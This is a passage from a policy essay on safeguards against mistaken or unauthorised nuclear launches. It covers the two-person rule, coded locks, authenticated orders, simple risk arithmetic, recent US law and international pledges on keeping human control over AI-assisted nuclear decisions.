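Feaver, testifying at the same hearing, distinguished a launch decision that the military brings to the president from one that the president initiates. In the first case, sensors have reported an attack and there are only minutes to decide. In the second, no missiles are on the way, and the many people who have to help turn the order into a plan have time to object. Consultation therefore does the least harm in the second case, where a rash president is the main worry.

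Several proposals use this distinction. In 2018 the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggested that before any first use of nuclear weapons, the defence secretary should certify that the order was genuine and the attorney general that it was legal. A bill by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu went further, and would have forbidden a first strike unless Congress had declared war.

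Critics object that the certifying officials work for the president, who could dismiss them. But dismissing a defence secretary takes time and warns everyone else that something is wrong. A better objection is that the delay could matter if an enemy were about to fire. Even then, the president would be choosing to start a nuclear war based on a prediction, and a second opinion from someone who has seen the intelligence seems worth a half-hour delay. The proposals would not help with a false alarm, because they leave retaliation to the president alone.

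### Safeguards below the president

The *two-person rule* forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together, at positions too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second launch centre, miles away, must do the same. The rule adds seconds to a launch, and it works on a ship because the second person is already aboard.

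The armed forces also screen the people they trust with nuclear weapons. In 1977, according to figures collected by the physician Herbert Abrams, the American military removed about 5,000 of the roughly 119,000 people in its screening programme, or about 4 percent, for reasons that included drug abuse, drinking and psychiatric problems. Most of them would never have misused a weapon, but at that rate of removal nobody should assume that everyone given this authority will stay fit for it.

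*Permissive action links*, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, resulted from a congressional visit to NATO bases in 1960. The visitors found West German jets on alert with American nuclear bombs, and only one American sentry with a rifle to stop the pilots from taking off with them. Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in 1962. Modern versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes.

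A coded lock prevents unauthorised use only if people handle the code properly. Blair, the former missile launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command had set the launch-enabling codes for Minuteman to eight zeros until 1977, so that nothing would slow down a real launch. The Air Force denied that anyone had ever used such a code to enable a missile. If Blair was right, the commanders had removed the lock's protection because they cared more about making sure that missiles would always launch when ordered.

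The US Navy resisted locks on its nuclear weapons for decades. It argued that foreign soldiers and terrorists could hardly steal a weapon from a ship at sea, and that a submarine might not be able to receive a code during a war. Both points are sound, but they don't address the risk that a captain and officers might agree to fire without an order. Until the 1990s, the crew of an American ballistic-missile submarine had everything it physically needed to launch its missiles.

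In the early 1990s, a panel led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, examined the risk of unauthorised launches, and in 1994 the Clinton administration decided to put coded controls on the submarines by 1997. A launch order now includes the combination to a safe aboard the submarine that holds a key the crew needs to fire. This arrangement locks the launch system rather than each warhead, and it shows that the Navy's objection about communications was weaker than it seemed. The crew has to wait for a launch order anyway, so it loses almost nothing by needing a combination that comes in the same message.

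*Authenticated orders* guard against forged and garbled messages, but not against a terrible order that is authentic. The crew compares a code in the message with one in a sealed packet, which two people open. Proving the president's identity, sending the message and making this check take up most of the five minutes that Blair allowed between the president's decision and the first launches.

Predelegation makes both locks and authentication ineffective. A captain with advance authority has to hold the code beforehand, so the lock is already open in practice. With no new order to authenticate, the captain must instead judge whether the conditions in the old one have been met, which is much harder, as the B-59 incident suggests.

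*Time limits* and *recall* deal with an order that is no longer wanted. Recall needs a working link to whoever is carrying out the order, but a time limit doesn't, because the authority expires on its own. During the Cold War, American bombers on airborne alert turned back at a set point unless they received an order to continue, so a broken radio meant no attack. Under a dead hand, or under Winnefeld's delayed launch once the president has given the order, a broken radio can mean that an attack goes ahead.

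Test missiles carry explosives that let a safety officer destroy them in flight, but the United States doesn't put these on its operational ballistic missiles, partly because an enemy might learn the signal. A nuclear cruise missile that flew for two or three hours would allow more time for a change of mind, which strengthens the case for having a way to stop it, but it would also give the enemy more time to use the signal.

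| Safeguard | Danger it reduces most | Time it costs | Does it survive delegation to a ship? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | Rash subordinate | Seconds | Yes, but the captain outranks the second person |
| Permissive action link | Rash subordinate, or a thief | Little if the code comes with the order | No, once the ship holds the code |
| Authenticated order | Crew acting on a false order | A few minutes | No, if the authority was given in advance |
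| Consultation before the president's order | Rash leader | Minutes to hours | No, except among the ship's own officers |
| Time-limited authority | Order no longer wanted | None at the moment of firing | Yes, even without communications |
| Recall | Order no longer wanted, or based on bad information | None before launch | Only while the ship is in contact, and not for ballistic missiles |

For a conventional interceptor, most of these safeguards would defeat the purpose, because there is no time to consult Washington about a missile that is six seconds away. A time limit on automatic mode, though, adds no delay at the moment of firing, and it protects against a captain forgetting to switch the system off.

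### How much a second person helps

Suppose that 100 captains each have the authority and the means to fire a nuclear weapon, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so wrongly in any year. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them fires is

*1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^100*

or about 1 percent a year. Over 30 years it comes to about 26 percent. Each captain is extremely reliable, and the arrangement is still frightening.

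If each ship must also have a second officer who is just as reliable and whose mistakes are independent of the captain's, the chance that both go wrong in the same year is 1 in 100 million for each ship, or about 1 in a million for the whole fleet. The actual risk would be lower still, because both would have to go wrong at the same moment.

This improvement depends on the two officers judging independently, and officers on the same ship do not. The captain writes the other officer's performance reports and has probably been right in every previous disagreement. If the second officer would go along with a wrongful order one time in four, the risk falls only to 1 in 400.

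| Arrangement on 100 ships | Yearly chance of wrongful use |
|---|---|
| The captain alone | About 1 in 100 |
| A second officer who gives in one time in four | About 1 in 400 |
| A second officer who is independent, except that one cause of error in ten misleads both | About 1 in 1,000 |
| A fully independent second officer | About 1 in 1,000,000 |

The third row covers shared fear and shared false data. Two men in a hot submarine with explosions outside are both likely to be frightened, and if their only radio message wrongly reports a war, they will both believe it.

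The same message may also reach other ships. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a false report of war goes to a whole fleet of 100 ships, and that only 5 percent of crews would fire because of it. If the report went out, at least one ship would almost certainly fire, and on average five would. Adding a third officer to each crew would help very little if all three read the same report.

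Shared assumptions can defeat a whole series of checks even when everyone is calm. In August 2007 airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six cruise missiles with nuclear warheads on to a B-52, which flew them to Louisiana. Several people were supposed to check the missiles, but they assumed the warheads were dummies. Nobody knew that the weapons were missing for about 36 hours. There was no danger of a launch. It is very unlikely that requiring one more signature would have made a difference.

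A second person is most useful as a check if they work in a different place, answer to a different superior and see different data. Someone at a distant second launch centre meets the first condition, but a second person on the same ship usually meets none.

Requiring two officers to agree also makes it less likely that a genuine order will be carried out. If each officer would independently fail to act on such an order 5 percent of the time, needing both raises the failure rate to nearly 10 percent. A country can easily accept that rate when it has several submarines at sea, but not for a gun defending one ship.

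### The rules in late 2026

The United States has little law on this subject. The main provision is section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, most of which expresses Congress's opinion. According to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, American policy is that artificial intelligence "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". These safeguards include checking messages from commanders and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The section has no penalty or reporting duty and doesn't define a "positive human action". Congress also welcomes in it the use of AI in early warning, secure communications and planning.

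Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, announced in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that final authorisation would remain "firmly under human control". That is a generous reading, because the text protects human action in carrying out the decision and assumes that the president makes it. An automatic launch system would plainly go against the policy, but the policy would be hard to enforce because it is worded with "should".

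Section 1638 also does not cover the information on which the president bases the decision. In July 2024 Markey and three other senators proposed stronger wording that would have kept a human in the loop for everything critical to "informing and executing" the decision (Congressional Record, 2024), but it did not become part of Section 1638. General Cotton's 2025 pledge used almost the same words, so Strategic Command has promised more than the law requires, but a later commander could drop that promise.

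Congress may soon replace Section 1638 with a firmer rule. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. The House committee's version gave the Pentagon more freedom. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiated for the final bill, but its announcement doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Section 1638 remains the law until the president signs a final bill that includes a ban.

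The Senate committee's draft also set conditions for autonomous weapons in general. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop the weapons and take manual control, and the weapons would have to record how they chose targets. Phalanx has a switch that stops it, so it might well satisfy a rule like this on paper, even when an incoming missile is too close for anyone to use it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the draft did not explain what human judgement would consist of.

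The draft's most useful idea may be a central record of failures and near misses, since armed forces learn a lot from both. But it gave the job of checking the weapons to a Pentagon testing office whose budget the administration wanted to cut by two-thirds.

For conventional weapons, the main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive does not require a human in the loop, though many officials believe it does. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before the Pentagon develops or fields them, but the 2023 text exempts supervised systems that defend a crewed ship against attacks too fast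 or too numerous for people to handle. Phalanx and Aegis fit that description well.

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum ordering a new version of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum also orders the armed forces to adopt AI faster and reverses several of Biden's oversight requirements. The deadline fell in early September, so the 2023 wording may no longer apply. CSIS argues that the rules should treat the whole chain of software between sensor and shooter as a weapon. That would be an improvement, because the worst mistakes aboard the Vincennes and the Gettysburg came well before anyone fired.

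Countries have made promises about human control of nuclear weapons, but no treaty. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. The White House's summary of the 2024 meeting between Biden and Xi is narrower, affirming human control only over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (Nextgov, 2024) connected Section 1638 with that meeting, but the two cover different steps.

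| Commitment | Information for the decision | The decision itself | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, British and French pledge, 2022 | Covered | Implied | Covered |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Only the security of messages from commanders | Assumed to be the president's | Covered |
| Senate committee's draft, 2026 | Not covered | Covered | Not spelled out |

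The left-hand column matters most for the risk of firing by mistake, and only the oldest pledge fully covers it. That pledge is also the hardest to keep, because AI already helps sort the intelligence that leaders see.

Russia has not joined the pledge. Its published doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. Perimeter is compatible with this as long as the president has authorised the officers in the bunker beforehand. At the United Nations, Russia has argued that existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons and has voted accordingly.

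The Congressional Research Service notes that a growing number of states want to regulate or ban such weapons. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations on them. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a similar resolution by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the United States joined the opponents. The committee also voted 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. The United States and Russia opposed it.

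These resolutions are not binding, and voting against one does not imply support for automatic launch. The United States, for example, opposed the nuclear resolution although it had already promised human control. But the votes suggest that the states with the most nuclear weapons would rather make their own commitments than accept ones written by others.

Other ways of reaching an agreement have become harder. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended that year without an agreed document. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (Perry World House, 2026) still suggests that AI in nuclear systems may offer more room for agreement than most other nuclear questions. In November, Perry World House announced a project to look for measures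 that Beijing and Washington might both accept. The search was only starting two years after Biden met Xi, which suggests that little has followed from their statement.

### What human control requires

A president can keep nearly all these promises by approving a strike that a machine recommended, based on evidence that a machine selected. Williams, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's September 2026 article, doubts that this is meaningful control if leaders depend on AI assessments or have to use AI to keep up. Approval is meaningful only if the person giving it has enough time, some independent information and real power to refuse.

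An officer needs enough time to check the computer's summary as well as respond to it. Suppose the officer has three minutes, the summary takes one minute to read, and a radar station takes four minutes to answer a query. The officer is in the loop but can only agree with the summary or reject it on a hunch. Durkalec and colleagues expect leaders to deliberate more when they have more time, and to deliberate a little even when an attack comes at very short notice. A faster computer could free some time for checking and deliberation, but commanders may instead use it to speed up the whole operation.

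In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball fears that speed will weaken human oversight of war plans as well as of the final decision. He quotes the head of Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI is "now integral" to the command's mission and enables it to analyse large amounts of data. A president with seven minutes to decide picks from options that others prepared months earlier. If software chose the targets and nobody properly examined them at the time, the president won't be able to do so during the briefing.

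**Independent information** means information from a source that the machine hasn't already processed, such as Strategic Air Command's direct line to some of the sensors in June 1980. A second screen fed by the same software would not have helped. Agahi expects AI to change how warning systems present information to leaders. A clearer display would be an improvement, but automation bias makes a clear but wrong display especially dangerous. One simple remedy is to have officers record their own judgement from the raw data before they see the computer's.

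**A power to refuse** exists only if people know what happens after they say no. Kehler, who had commanded all American nuclear forces, could not say what would happen. An organisation could settle in advance whom the objector calls, whether to delay the launch, and for how long. It could also run drills in which the right response is to stop, and reward the people who do. Refusal has to be rare for deterrence to work, so it makes sense to limit it to set grounds, such as an order that fails authentication, conflicts with sensor data or is plainly illegal.

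The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to look for weaknesses of this kind through *fail-safe reviews*, which are independent, periodic examinations of how a nuclear system could cause accidental or unauthorised use. Kirkpatrick's panel carried out such a review, and the coded controls on American submarines are a good reason to repeat it. Williams adds that nuclear officers and the people who build advanced AI mostly don't understand each other's work, so a useful review would need both. Besides the launch system, it would have to examine intelligence reports and targeting software that nobody classifies as nuclear.

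A review like this can test whether the humans present actually control the decision to fire. The reviewers could feed a plausible false attack into an exercise, without warning the participants, and record who questioned it, what evidence they used and how many minutes they had left. If everyone approved firing, the reviewers would do better to recommend a separate data line or a longer delay than another approver.

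Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states should negotiate agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Some of these agreements would be very hard to verify, because nobody can inspect software for a hidden automatic mode. States could still exchange review methods and lists of the decisions they reserve for people. Each state would gain from its own review even if a rival cheated, because avoiding a mistaken launch also avoids the retaliation.
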